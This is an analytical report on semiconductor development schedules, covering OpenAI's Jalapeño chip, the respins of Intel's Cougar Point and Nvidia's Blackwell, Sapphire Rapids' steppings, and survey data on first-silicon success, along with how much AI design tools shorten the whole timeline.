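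In early December 2026, OpenAI was still arranging where to put its Jalapeño chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that OpenAI was negotiating with SB Energy, a company majority-owned by SoftBank, to lease a data centre for about 300 megawatts of the chips.

More packaging lines and data centres would shorten the time between first deployment and volume production, so not all of that time is serial latency. Futurum points out that Jalapeño competes with chips from Google and Meta for TSMC's scarce packaging capacity. Data centres are also a constraint. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company's forecast took account of the availability of sites, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

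### How much faster the whole project was

The effect of a faster design depends on how long the design would otherwise have taken. Futurum considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading AI chip, while Tom's Hardware gives the same range as typical for a custom chip designed from scratch. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for high-performance chips on the newest processes. A baseline of 24 months is consistent with all three estimates.

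Getting from tape-out in November 2025 to first deployment at the end of 2026 takes about 13 months, so the project takes 9 + 13 = 22 months. With a 24-month design, it would have taken 24 + 13 = 37 months. The nine-month design was 2.7 times faster (24/9), but it made the whole project only 1.7 times faster (37/22). If OpenAI could have designed the chip instantly, the project would still have taken 13 months, 1.7 times faster than the 22-month project (22/13).

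The next table repeats the calculation with the 16-month count and with the finish set at the end of 2027, when most of the chips are due. It uses a conventional design time of 24 months throughout.

| Design time | Finish | After tape-out (months) | Total (months) | Total with a 24-month design | Speedup so far | Further speedup from an instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | First deployment | 13 | 22 | 37 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
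| 16 months | First deployment | 13 | 29 | 37 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | Volume production | 25 | 34 | 49 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 16 months | Volume production | 25 | 41 | 49 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The 16-month rows probably understate the speedup, because they count from the first hiring while the 24-month estimate does not. The 9-month rows probably overstate it, because they leave out early architecture work that estimates "from concept" include. Counting 12 months from the architecture concept is fairer and gives a speedup of about 1.5 to first deployment (37/25).

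The speedup to first deployment also depends on the length of the conventional design. Jalapeño's nine-month design gives a speedup of 1.4 over an 18-month design and 2.2 over a 36-month one. Shortening the design from 24 months to nine raises the share of the schedule after tape-out from 35% to 59%.

These figures assume that AI saved no time after tape-out, although it helped with bring-up and wrote many of the kernels. If a conventional team would have needed three more months for this work, its project would have taken 40 months and Jalapeño's speedup would be 1.8. Better AI could shorten the 13 months further, since making the first samples took only about six of them. If the design and all the work after the samples arrived were instant, the project would take six months, which is 3.7 times faster than it was. This is unrealistic while qualification includes long physical tests, but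 it shows that the limit on the speedup depends heavily on how much of the laboratory work AI can accelerate.

### How much of the gain came from AI

OpenAI has described AI's contribution in different ways. In June, it attributed the nine-month timeline to close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise and the use of AI for parts of the design. In August, it wrote that AI had enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months, and did not mention Broadcom in that context.

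Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, which covers much of the work of turning a design into a layout that a fab can make, and supplied networking technology. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom extensively reuses its own logic across customers' chips, so parts of Jalapeño may have needed little new design. Futurum says Broadcom had spent a decade developing packaging methods for custom AI chips, much of it through its work on Google's. A company without such a partner would probably have taken longer, even with the same AI tools.

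OpenAI's team had other advantages. It was experienced and well funded, and it knew in detail which models the chip would run. It also started from scratch, so the chip did not have to work with software written for an earlier version. Shan and colleagues see Jalapeño as proof that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also mention the money, the pragmatic design decisions and the quality of the team.

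Nobody has published an estimate that separates AI's share from these other causes, but a rough range is possible. Brockman's remark that AI saved weeks seems to refer mainly to optimising components, so the total saving may be larger. If AI saved only two months, the whole project would have taken 24 months without it instead of 22, so AI made it 1.1 times faster. If AI saved half of the 15 months between a 24-month design and a nine-month one, the project was 1.3 times faster. The figure reaches 1.7 only if AI saved all 15 months.

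## Repairs in the wiring layers: Intel's Cougar Point and Nvidia's Blackwell

OpenAI apparently made the second version of Jalapeño to improve a chip that already worked. When a company has to repair a fault, the delay depends on how much of the chip the fab has to rebuild. Intel shipped a corrected version of its Cougar Point chipset within weeks in 2011, because the change was in the upper wiring and could be made on partly built wafers. Nvidia's 2024 repair to its Blackwell AI processor delayed production by at least three months, but Nvidia has published much less about it.

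### Repairs without new masks

Some faults can be fixed with software alone. Many processors run microcode, low-level instructions that a computer can replace each time it starts. According to TechPowerUp, Intel found in July 2024 that some of its desktop processors were wearing out because their microcode requested too high a voltage. New microcode can lower the voltage without a new chip, but it can't reverse damage already done.

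A workaround may not prevent a delay. AMD's Barcelona server processor had a fault that could halt the machine under certain conditions. Software and firmware updates avoided the problem, but the chip was still six months late, according to The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011). Workarounds often switch off or avoid the faulty circuit, which can make the chip slower.

If the circuit itself has to change, engineers can first try the repair on a single chip with a focused ion beam. The beam can dig through the insulation and cut a wire. It can also join two wires by breaking down a suitable gas, which leaves a line of metal between them. An edit usually takes hours or days, and programmers can use a few edited chips while they wait for the respin. The method can't supply customers because the machine edits chips one at a time. Reaching the lowest wires or making more than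 a few changes is also hard.

### Changing only the wiring

The fab builds a chip's transistors first and the wiring on top. A metal-layer respin changes only the wiring, so the fab can reuse the transistor masks. Designers scatter spare cells across the chip for such repairs. These are small circuits, such as single logic gates, that do nothing in the original design. If a repair needs another gate, engineers wire in a spare one nearby. A repair that only disconnects something needs no spares. Adding a large circuit is usually impossible because it would need too many spares, and the wires to distant ones might be too slow.

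Intel repaired a USB 3.0 fault in its 8-series chipset by changing the metal layers, which produced a stepping called C2, according to btarunr in *Intel Fixes 8-series Chipset USB 3.0 Erratum*.

Reusing masks saves money. If a $30 million set for a leading process contained 100 masks of equal price, replacing four of them for a repair would cost $1.2 million. In practice, masks for the upper wiring are cheaper than average because the wires there are wider.

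Reusing masks saves little time if the fab starts again with blank wafers, which still have to go through every step. Companies therefore often ask the fab to hold some wafers once the transistors are finished. When the new masks arrive, these wafers need only their wiring. Each wiring layer normally needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the holes that connect them to the layer below. An AI processor with nineteen wiring layers would need at least 38 masks, which would take 38 to 57 days at 1 to 1.5 days per mask. Wafers held just below the top four layers would take only 8 to 12 days to finish.

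A company that holds wafers risks having to scrap them if the fault turns out to be in a layer that the fab has already built.

The table gives rough estimates for a leading AI chip. The respin totals use the earlier figures of 11 days for the first masks and 63 to 84 days for packaging and test, but exclude the time to find the fault and design the repair.

| Repair | New masks | Time in the fab | Time until corrected chips are ready |
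|---|---|---|---|
| Software or microcode | None | None | As long as the software takes |
| Ion-beam edit | None | None | Hours or days, for a few chips |
| Wiring respin, wafers held below the top four layers | A few | 8–12 days | 82–107 days |
| Wiring respin, wafers held after the transistors | A few to about 38 | 38–57 days | 112–152 days |
| Full respin | Up to a full set, over $30 million at 2nm | 120 days | 194–215 days |

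When wafers have already been built up to just below the top wiring layers, packaging and test take more than three-quarters of the total time. An ordinary chip with simpler packaging would be ready much sooner.

### The fault in Cougar Point

Cougar Point, sold as the Intel 6 Series chipset, was a support chip that connected Intel's new Sandy Bridge processors to disks and other devices. On 31 January 2011, Intel announced that some of the chip's SATA ports, which connect disk and DVD drives, could degrade over time, and it stopped shipping the chip. Affected computers had been shipping since 9 January.

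*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) reports a more detailed explanation from Intel's Steve Smith. The chip had six SATA ports, two fast and four slower. One transistor in the circuit that supplied timing signals to the slower ports had a very thin insulating layer, so it needed only a low voltage. Intel had given it too high a voltage, which caused excess current to leak through it, and on some chips the leak could grow until the ports failed. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer had a use, so Intel fixed the problem by disconnecting the transistor's voltage supply.

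A respin can add faults as well as remove them. The first version of Cougar Point did not have this fault. Intel introduced it with the B stepping, the only stepping that reached customers.

### How the fault passed the tests

Cougar Point passed tests by Intel and the computer makers that covered temperature, voltage and time, according to *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money* (Burt, 2011). The problem emerged when some computer makers tested their systems at high voltages and temperatures, after Intel had shipped well over 100,000 chips, as Intel explained in CRN's *Intel Assesses Damage Of Cougar Point Chipset Flaw*. High voltage and heat both make chips age faster.

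Intel initially described the fault as statistical, meaning that it affected only some chips. Shimpi (2011), in *Intel Discovers Bug in 6-Series Chipset*, explained that such faults are hard to find in small samples. But Intel's failure estimates suggest that small samples were not the main problem. It expected about 5% of chips to fail in three years of normal use and up to 15% with heavy use. If engineers had aged 100 chips by the equivalent of three years of normal use, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

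A shorter test could easily have missed the fault. If failures came at a steady rate, a test that aged 100 chips by three months would have had a 66% chance of producing no failures. Wear usually causes more failures late in a chip's life than early, so the real chance was probably higher. Intel's tests therefore may not have aged the chips enough, or the longest tests may have used an earlier stepping without the fault, but Intel has not said which.

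### Three weeks to a corrected chip

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Affected computers start shipping |
| About 24 January | Intel reproduces the failure |
| By 30 January | Intel finds the cause, designs the repair and estimates failure rates |
| 31 January | Intel announces the fault and says it has begun making a new version |
| 7 February | Intel brings the expected shipping date forward to mid-February |
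| February | Corrected chips start shipping |
| By 2 April | Supply catches up with demand |

Shimpi estimates that Intel took a couple of days to find the cause and a few more to work out the consequences. PC Perspective (2011) reports that the engineers identified the error and its solution only around the weekend before the announcement.

Intel at first expected to ship corrected chips in late February, but in its update of 7 February it moved the date to the middle of the month (Intel, 2011). Shipments did begin in February, according to the company's quarterly report (Intel, 2011), which doesn't give the day. If Intel kept to its revised date, it shipped corrected chips about three weeks after reproducing the failure and two weeks after announcing the fault.

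Two weeks would be very short for making a chip from a blank wafer. The 28nm process described earlier took about 40 days, not counting packaging. Cougar Point used an older 65nm process with fewer layers, but it would probably have needed several weeks. Intel could move faster because it changed only the upper wiring. The Register reports that the masks for the lower layers stayed the same and that many chips already in production could still get the repair. According to CRN, Intel needed to change just one metal layer.

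The factory therefore had the equivalent of held wafers, even if nobody had planned it, because a fab that starts new lots every day always has some about to reach any given layer. Intel also reduced the time that chips spent in its factories, as its finance chief, Stacy Smith, told investors in April (Statementdog, *英特爾 (INTC) 2011 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, 2011). Because Intel owned its fabs, it could put these wafers ahead of other products without having to negotiate for priority, as a foundry's customer must.

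Intel also sold the old version while it increased production of the new one. No driver or firmware update could repair the slower ports, according to Shimpi, but the two faster ports were sound, and a laptop with only two drives might never use the slower ones. On 7 February, at the request of computer makers, Intel resumed shipments of the old version for systems that the fault did not affect.

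### What the fault cost Intel

In January, Intel forecast that the fault would reduce first-quarter revenue by $300 million and cost another $700 million in repairs and replacements. The Register and others reported a total of $1 billion. The actual cost was lower. Intel recovered without losing revenue, according to its *CFO Commentary on First-Quarter 2011 Results* (2011), and its quarterly report listed $654 million in repair and replacement costs.

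Intel had shipped slightly fewer than eight million of the chips, so the cost was about $82 per chip. Most were already attached to motherboards, which made them expensive to replace. The new masks were probably a tiny part of the total.

### Blackwell's mask change

The fault in Nvidia's Blackwell affected the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A company with a yield of 40% has to process twice as many wafers as it would at 80% to get the same number of good chips. If the failures appear only after packaging, each one also wastes the expensive memory mounted beside the processor.

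Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and later told investors that shipments would start in the second quarter, according to Quartz. That quarter ended on 28 July. CRN's *Nvidia* recounts that reports of a delay of three months or more appeared in early August.

On 28 August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". She said Nvidia had shipped samples in the second quarter and would start increasing production in the fourth, when it expected several billion dollars in Blackwell revenue. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said the mask change was complete and no functional changes had been necessary, according to The Next Platform (2024).

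Fortune (2024) treated the new date as falling late within an earlier plan to begin shipping in the second half of the year. But production chips were at least three months later than the second-quarter target, because Nvidia's fourth quarter did not begin until 28 October.

In October, Huang openly called the problem a design flaw. He said the chip worked, but the flaw caused a low yield and was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Reuters, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*, 2024). He also said a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip that all had to enter production at the same time, and he credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover (ITPro, *Jensen Huang just issued a big update on Nvidia's Blackwell chip flaws*). By then the repair was months old, and the corrected processors were about to enter mass production (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits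 AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'*).

Few details of the flaw are public. Capacity's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* places it in the processor die and says TSMC discovered it late. Unconfirmed reports in 2024 pointed to the top wiring layers and the bumps that connect the die to its package. Nvidia has not said which layers it changed, when it learned of the problem or how low the yield was.

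The dates suggest that TSMC did not have to start with blank wafers to make Nvidia's repair. Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's 5nm process, so wafers probably spend 70 to 81 days in the fab and then 63 to 84 days in packaging and test. If TSMC had started with blank wafers on 28 August, the first finished chips would have arrived between early January and early February 2025. But Kress, quoted in Voronoi's *Nvidia Delivered Strong Q4 Earnings, But the Stock is Down*, said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January.

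Nvidia could hardly have sold that much if all the chips had come from wafers started after the August announcement. TSMC may have been using the new masks for some time by then, or it may have added new upper layers to part-built wafers, as Intel did. Nvidia may also have sold working chips from the old, low-yielding version.

The cost is uncertain too. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in the second quarter, mainly because it set money aside for low-yielding Blackwell material and sold a higher proportion of new products. Game Industry Library, summarising the company's quarterly filing, links $908 million of inventory provisions to Blackwell, but that figure may include other stock. Even a tenth of that amount would pay for three mask sets at $30 million each.

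Lost time can cost more than either. Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay to an AI chip costs billions of dollars. Nvidia probably lost less than that suggests, because customers kept buying its older Hopper processors while they waited for Blackwell.

### Finding the fault, designing the repair and waiting for the fab

| | Cougar Point | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Four ports could fail with age | Too few chips on each wafer worked |
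| When the company found it | After shipping almost eight million chips | Before volume production |
| Finding the cause | A few days once Intel had reproduced the failure | Unknown |
| Designing the repair | Days at most | Unknown, but complete by 28 August 2024 |
| Waiting for corrected chips | About two weeks for the first, up to nine for full supply | At least two months from the finished repair to the start of the production increase |

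Better tools for diagnosis and design would have shortened Intel's repair by at most about a week. Intel planned to ship the first corrected chips in mid-February, 22 days after it reproduced the failure, and diagnosis and design took about seven of those days. If that work had been instant, the first chips would have arrived in 15 days, or 1.5 times faster. Full supply, which took up to 68 days, would have arrived in up to 61, or 1.1 times faster.

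This calculation does not count the extra part-built wafers that can still take the repair if the diagnosis is quick. While engineers work on a repair, lots continue to pass the layer that has to change, unless the fab stops them. Each day saved could therefore bring full supply forward by more than a day.

Tools could have helped Intel much more before tape-out. The design data should have shown both the transistor's thin insulation and the voltage connected to it, so a program could have compared them. Such checks exist, but they catch only mistakes that someone has written a rule for. AI might catch others by reviewing every difference between two steppings, including power supplied to a transistor that is no longer used. Finding the fault before tape-out would have avoided the repair and the $654 million cost.

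Blackwell's flaw was probably harder to find on a computer. Yield depends on how a design interacts with the manufacturing process, and software can predict it only as well as engineers understand that process. They improve their models with measurements from real wafers, which take months to make. Better software could help them analyse failed chips and redesign the masks sooner, but they would still have to wait for new wafers to find out whether the yield had improved.

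## How many passes a chip needs: Intel's Sapphire Rapids and the 2026 industry survey

Cougar Point and Blackwell each had a fault that its maker fixed with one mask change. Other chips go back to the fab several times. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor reportedly went through twelve steppings, and in a 2026 survey only 5% of respondents working on manufactured chips reported first-silicon success. Every extra pass adds months, so the number of passes can affect the schedule more than how fast engineers design the chip. The number of passes depends on how many faults engineers miss before tape-out and how many of those they can find in each new version.

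### From first power-on to the cause of a failure

Once bring-up has found a configuration that starts reliably, validation engineers run short tests written for the chip, then an operating system, then real applications. Real software exposes faults that the short tests miss because it combines the chip's features in ways the test writers didn't anticipate. For example, a database might fill a memory queue just as a network card interrupts one core and another core is going to sleep.

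Engineers repeat the tests at many voltages, temperatures and clock speeds and plot which combinations pass. The pattern of failures is a clue to the fault. If a chip fails at high speed but passes at a lower speed or a higher voltage, a signal is probably arriving too late. If it fails in the same way at every setting, the logic is probably wrong. Companies may also ask the fab to make some wafers with deliberately fast or slow transistors, to check that the design tolerates normal manufacturing variation.

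When a test fails, the engineers try to make it fail again. This can be hard because memory timing, network traffic and temperature differ slightly from run to run. Suppose a fault stops a chip once every ten hours on average. Even without a repair, the chip has a 5% chance of running for 30 hours without failing, so the engineers need about 30 hours without a failure to be reasonably sure that a repair has worked. Thirty chips can complete those hours in one hour if all of them have the fault, so much of this testing does not add serial latency.

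Next, the engineers locate the fault. They simplify the test, switch off parts of the chip and look for the first signal that had the wrong value. They usually try to recreate the failure in a simulator or emulator, where they can see far more signals, and then trace it to a mistake in the RTL, the circuit or the specification.

It makes sense to collect as many faults as possible before ordering new masks, but one fault can hide others. If a memory controller doesn't work, engineers can't run the software that depends on it and may not find other faults until the next stepping arrives.

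### Why faults survive until there is a chip

A chip running at 2 GHz goes through two billion clock cycles in a second. The table shows how long the same number of cycles takes before the chip is made, at typical speeds for a large design.

| Platform | Cycles per second | Time for two billion cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chip | 2 billion | 1 second |
| Emulator | 1 million | 33 minutes |
| RTL simulator | 100 | 231 days |

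Mishra and colleagues estimate that simulating one second of operation takes about thirty years, which assumes a simulator that runs at only about two cycles per second. Simulators slow down as designs get bigger, so both figures can be right.

Starting an operating system might take 20 seconds on the finished chip, 11 hours on the emulator and almost 13 years in the simulator. A company can run thousands of simulations at once, but it can't split one long run among them, because each cycle starts from the state the previous cycle left. With more simulators, it can run more short tests, but these may never reach a fault that appears only after a long run.

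For example, a counter that overflows after 2^40 cycles (about 1.1 trillion) does so in nine minutes on the finished chip but takes nearly 13 days on the emulator. Engineers can avoid the wait by starting the counter just below its limit, but only if they think to test that counter.

Prototypes built from field-programmable gate arrays are faster than emulators. Siemens (2026) announced that engineers using its prototyping system with Nvidia had captured tens of trillions of cycles in a few days. Siemens, which sells the system, considers simulation and emulation practical only up to millions of cycles or, at best, a few billion. Thirty trillion cycles would be a large advance, but one chip running at 2 GHz completes that many in about four hours, and a laboratory with 100 chips could run them in two and a half minutes.

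Some faults survive because engineers checked the parts of the chip separately. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even when a block is correct and software starts on an emulator. Different teams may have made conflicting assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the power-management team might assume that a block can lose power whenever it is idle, while the firmware team assumes that the block will keep its settings.

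### Locating bugs in silicon

The hundred or so signals that engineers can record in silicon usually go into a small memory on the chip, which overwrites its oldest data when it fills up. If this memory holds 4,000 cycles, it covers two microseconds at 2 GHz. An error may corrupt a value that no program reads until a billion cycles later. By the time the test fails, half a second has passed and newer data has overwritten the record of the error.

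*Effective Post-Silicon Validation of System-on-Chips Using Quick Error Detection* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2014) addresses this delay with QED, a method that rewrites an existing test to detect errors sooner. QED divides the processor's registers and the test's memory into two halves with the same starting values. The processor executes a group of instructions using one half, repeats it using the other, and compares the results. If they differ, an error has occurred since the last comparison. For faults outside the processor cores, such as in the memory controllers, the test also keeps reading stored values and comparing the copies, rather than waiting until the program uses them.

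Lin and colleagues tried QED on an Intel Core i7 and another commercial chip, and in simulations of an open-source processor with faults modelled on real ones. In ordinary tests, billions of cycles could pass before an error became visible. QED cut this by up to nine orders of magnitude, to a few hundred cycles for most of the faults. A few hundred cycles would fit easily in the 4,000-cycle memory. QED also caught up to four times as many faults. It needs no extra hardware, so engineers can use it on existing chips.

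QED misses a fault if the circuit always gives the same wrong answer, because both copies will be wrong in the same way and the comparison will pass. The extra instructions also change the timing of a test, which can hide a fault. Engineers therefore create a family of tests with the comparisons at different intervals.

In *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection*, Singh, Lin and colleagues extended the method with a program that searches mathematically for a short series of instructions after which the two copies disagree. The search works on the design and does not need a failing chip, so engineers can also use it before tape-out. On an open-source processor with 500 million transistors, it located difficult bugs in a few hours, whereas engineers might take days or even months by hand.

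### Sapphire Rapids

Sapphire Rapids is the code name for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors. The largest versions have four processor dies in one package, and the design introduced new kinds of memory and device connections as well as circuits for AI, encryption and moving data. Engineers had to test these features together as well as separately.

Intel changed its public schedule several times.

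| Date | Intel's statement or action |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Plans to deliver the processor in the second half of 2021 |
| June 2021 | Adds validation time and moves production to the first quarter of 2022, with volume growing from the second |
| First quarter of 2022 | Ships the first versions to selected customers |
| June 2022 | Expects volume to grow later in the year than planned, because validation needs more time |
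| November 2022 | Sets the launch for 10 January 2023 |
| 10 January 2023 | Launches the processor |

Intel's 2020 plan called for delivering Sapphire Rapids in the second half of 2021, so the launch came 12 to 18 months late. AMD launched its competing processor, Genoa, two months before Sapphire Rapids.

The figure of a dozen steppings comes from a leak. In August 2022, the German hardware site Igor's Lab reported that Intel had made versions A0, A1, B0, C0, C1, C2, D0, E0, E2, E3, E4 and E5 and had dealt with about 500 bugs. Intel did not confirm either number. Igor's Lab also expected a launch between early February and early March 2023, about a month later than the actual launch.

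Intel's release notes for its February 2023 Sapphire Rapids microcode support part of the leaked list, as they include steppings E2, E3, E4 and E5. The letter E also suggests earlier versions, since companies normally start with A, but the labels don't show how many there were, and even the leaked list has no E1.

Intel can hardly have made all twelve versions one after another as full passes. If the first chips had reached its laboratory three years before the launch, each of the eleven respins would have had 3.3 months. Processing wafers on a comparable process takes at least 60 days, and ordinary packaging and test takes at least four weeks. That would have left less than two weeks per respin to make the masks, test the chips, find the faults and design the repairs.

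The twelve steppings of Sapphire Rapids were probably not twelve full trips through the fab, one after another. By the usual labeling convention, the four changes of letter were large revisions and the other seven were smaller ones, probably quick changes to the wiring. Intel may also have begun some versions before it had finished testing the previous ones.

It is also unclear how much of the delay the respins caused. Intel publicly attributed the delays of 2021 and 2022 to validation, which could mean more testing, more respins or both. The total delay was long enough for two or three six-month passes.

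Validation still missed a fault that could interrupt a server under certain conditions. After finding it, Intel paused shipments of some versions with fewer cores in mid-2023. Intel fixed the fault with new firmware, so these chips did not need another stepping.

### First-silicon success across the industry

Sapphire Rapids is an extreme case, but chips that go into production without a respin have become rare. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed engineers with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The figures below are for IC/ASIC projects, which produce manufactured chips. (An ASIC is a chip made for a particular use.)

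| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

The 2020 results come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2021). Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), an article with the same main title, gives the 2022 results and reports that about 30% of projects had achieved first-silicon success over the previous twenty years. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of IC/ASIC respondents needed multiple spins before production. A spin is any pass through manufacturing, including the first, so a chip with one respin has had two spins.

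Logic and functional errors are still a major cause of respins, according to the same article, but respondents also named firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. In 2020, according to Siemens, 41% of respondents with respins blamed the tuning of analogue circuits (which handle continuously varying voltages), 11% blamed safety features and 10% blamed security features. These shares can total more than 100% because one respin often fixes several faults.

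In 2022, the leading causes of respins after logic errors were analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, in that order, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Only about 16% of the analogue cases were on the newest processes, at 7nm or below, and nearly half of designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a respin because of analogue problems.

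Many logic errors come from a specification that was wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the software company Synopsys says that 70% of respins are design errors due to changes in the specification. Siemens treats design errors and specification problems as separate causes, so the 70% may combine the two. The difference matters for AI tools because an agent that checks RTL against a specification can find a design error, but may approve a design that correctly implements a wrong specification.

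The decline has several possible causes. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, argues in *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands have started designing chips without the experience of established chipmakers, and that many of them underestimate verification. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people.

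Chips have also become harder to check. Siemens reports that 97% of IC/ASIC projects in the 2026 survey had at least one embedded processor, and that verification took an average of 49% of project time. Foster does not attribute the decline to any one of these changes.

### How much weight the 5 per cent can bear

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on IC/ASIC projects. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is only 16 people. Chance is still unlikely to explain the fall of 9.4 percentage points in two years, because the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about 2.4 points either way.

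A more serious problem is that the mix of participants changed. Until 2022, Siemens recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site. From 2024, it used a company that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience, as Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains. This probably brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear about different faults than verification engineers see. Siemens therefore warns against directly comparing surveys from before and after the change.

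First-silicon success fell from 32% to 24% under the old method and from 14.4% to 5% under the new one, so the downward trend does not depend on comparing figures across the change in method. Only the fall from 24% to 14.4% spans that change. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described the 2024 sample as drawn from several industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with the later account. If recruitment changed after the 2024 survey, the fall from 14.4% to 5% spans the change instead.

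The mix of projects may also affect the success rate. The 2026 survey had an especially large number of participants working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. A survey with more makers of simple sensors and power chips might have found a higher rate.

The answers are also self-reported, and the survey counts respondents rather than chips, so two engineers on the same project could both report the same respin. They may also disagree about what counts as a respin, for instance when a company improves a chip that already works, as OpenAI apparently did with Jalapeño. Missing first-silicon success can also be part of a company's plan. Semiconductor Engineering notes that large companies making chips for their own use often budget for a respin, and Schirrmeister says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

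Siemens also has a commercial interest in the results, because a fall in first-silicon success gives chip companies a reason to buy verification tools. As a precaution, it had Wilson Research Group carry out the survey, and in 2024 it excluded its sales team's customer list. The 5% figure is probably a poor estimate for all chips, but it is good evidence that most teams working on complex ones expect or need more than one pass.

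### The schedule for several passes

The earlier formula put everything after tape-out into a single number, L. To show the effect of respins, let D be the time for the original design, F the time for one pass through fabrication and packaging, V the time to validate the result and R the time to redesign the chip before the next pass. With n passes, the project takes

T = D + n(F + V) + (n − 1)R.

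The last version goes into production without a redesign, so there is one fewer redesign than passes. Suppose D is 18 months, F is six, V is two and R is one. The next table compares this project with one in which AI makes design and redesign ten times faster.

| Passes (n) | Original schedule (months) | Design and redesign ten times faster (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
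| 2 | 35 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 44 | 26.0 | 1.7 |

For example, the original schedule with three passes is 18 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 44 months. Each extra pass adds nine months, as much as doubling the design speed would save. Even with tools that make design work ten times faster, a project that needs three passes takes as long as a conventional project that needs only one.

The formula gives every pass the same length, but a wiring repair can be much quicker than a full pass, and the last round of validation usually takes longer because it includes qualification. A team can also begin the next version while still testing the previous one, as Intel may have done with Sapphire Rapids.

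Later passes must succeed far more often than first passes, which succeed about 5% of the time. If every pass had the same 5% chance, the average chip would need 1/0.05 = 20 passes. With the numbers above, this would take 197 months, or more than 16 years, which is longer than real companies spend on a chip.

This is to be expected, because a respin starts from a chip that mostly works, and engineers know many of its faults. A repair can still introduce a new fault, as Intel's did in Cougar Point. The survey's earlier results also showed success on the second attempt improving between 2012 and 2018, even as first-silicon success got worse, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*.

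Let p be the chance that the first pass succeeds and q the chance for each later one. A chip fails its first pass with probability 1 − p and then needs an average of 1/q more, so the average number of passes is

1 + (1 − p)/q.

If q is 50%, which is only a guess, a first-pass success rate of 5% gives an average of 2.9 passes. At the 2020 rate of 32%, the average would be 2.4. The fall since 2020 would have added about half a pass, or five months, to the average project. This delay is smaller than the fall suggests because most chips already needed a respin in 2020. If q has also fallen, the added delay is longer.

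### Whether better tools can reduce the number of passes

Even if F stays the same, design tools can reduce n by finding faults before tape-out. With the tenfold tools in the example, the average project takes 25.2 months at a 5% first-pass success rate. Raising that rate to 50% would reduce the average to two passes and 17.9 months.

Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal verification (mathematical proof) and other advanced methods had fewer respins in the 2024 survey. This is some evidence that better checking works, but the companies that use these methods may also have more experienced engineers, so the methods may not explain the whole difference.

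However, the success rate has fallen while the tools have improved. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their work. AI as currently used has not been enough to reverse the decline, but it may still have prevented respins, since nobody knows how low the success rate would have been without it.

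The survey also mostly reflects older design tools, because a company knows how many passes a chip needed only once the chip is ready for production. On the conventional schedule, a chip that was ready in mid-2026 after two or three passes was started between late 2022 and mid-2023 and first taped out between spring 2024 and early 2025. The AI agents that helped with Jalapeño came too late for most of such a chip's design. If they do prevent respins, much of the effect should appear only in later surveys.

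Better tools will probably help most with logic errors, which engineers can find on a computer if they run the right test. Faults in analogue circuits are harder to predict in software, as Blackwell's yield flaw was. Finding errors in how hardware and software interact takes long test runs, so faster prototypes may help more there than writing RTL faster.

The number of passes also depends on whether companies use the time they save for more checking. A team that instead tapes out at once and uses the first chips to find faults might need more passes and more masks.

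## Attempts to make fabrication faster: Rapidus and Terafab

Companies can shorten each pass as well as reduce the number of passes. Fabrication takes about 120 of the 194 to 215 days needed to make a 2nm AI chip, and lots spend most of those 120 days waiting for machines. Fabs already rush a few lots through, and Rapidus, a Japanese foundry, wants to move every lot that fast. Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to put all stages of production in one building.

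### Hot lots

A hot lot is a batch of wafers that goes to the front of the queue at every machine, so it waits only for the machine to finish its current job. It still goes through every step, so priority saves only waiting time.

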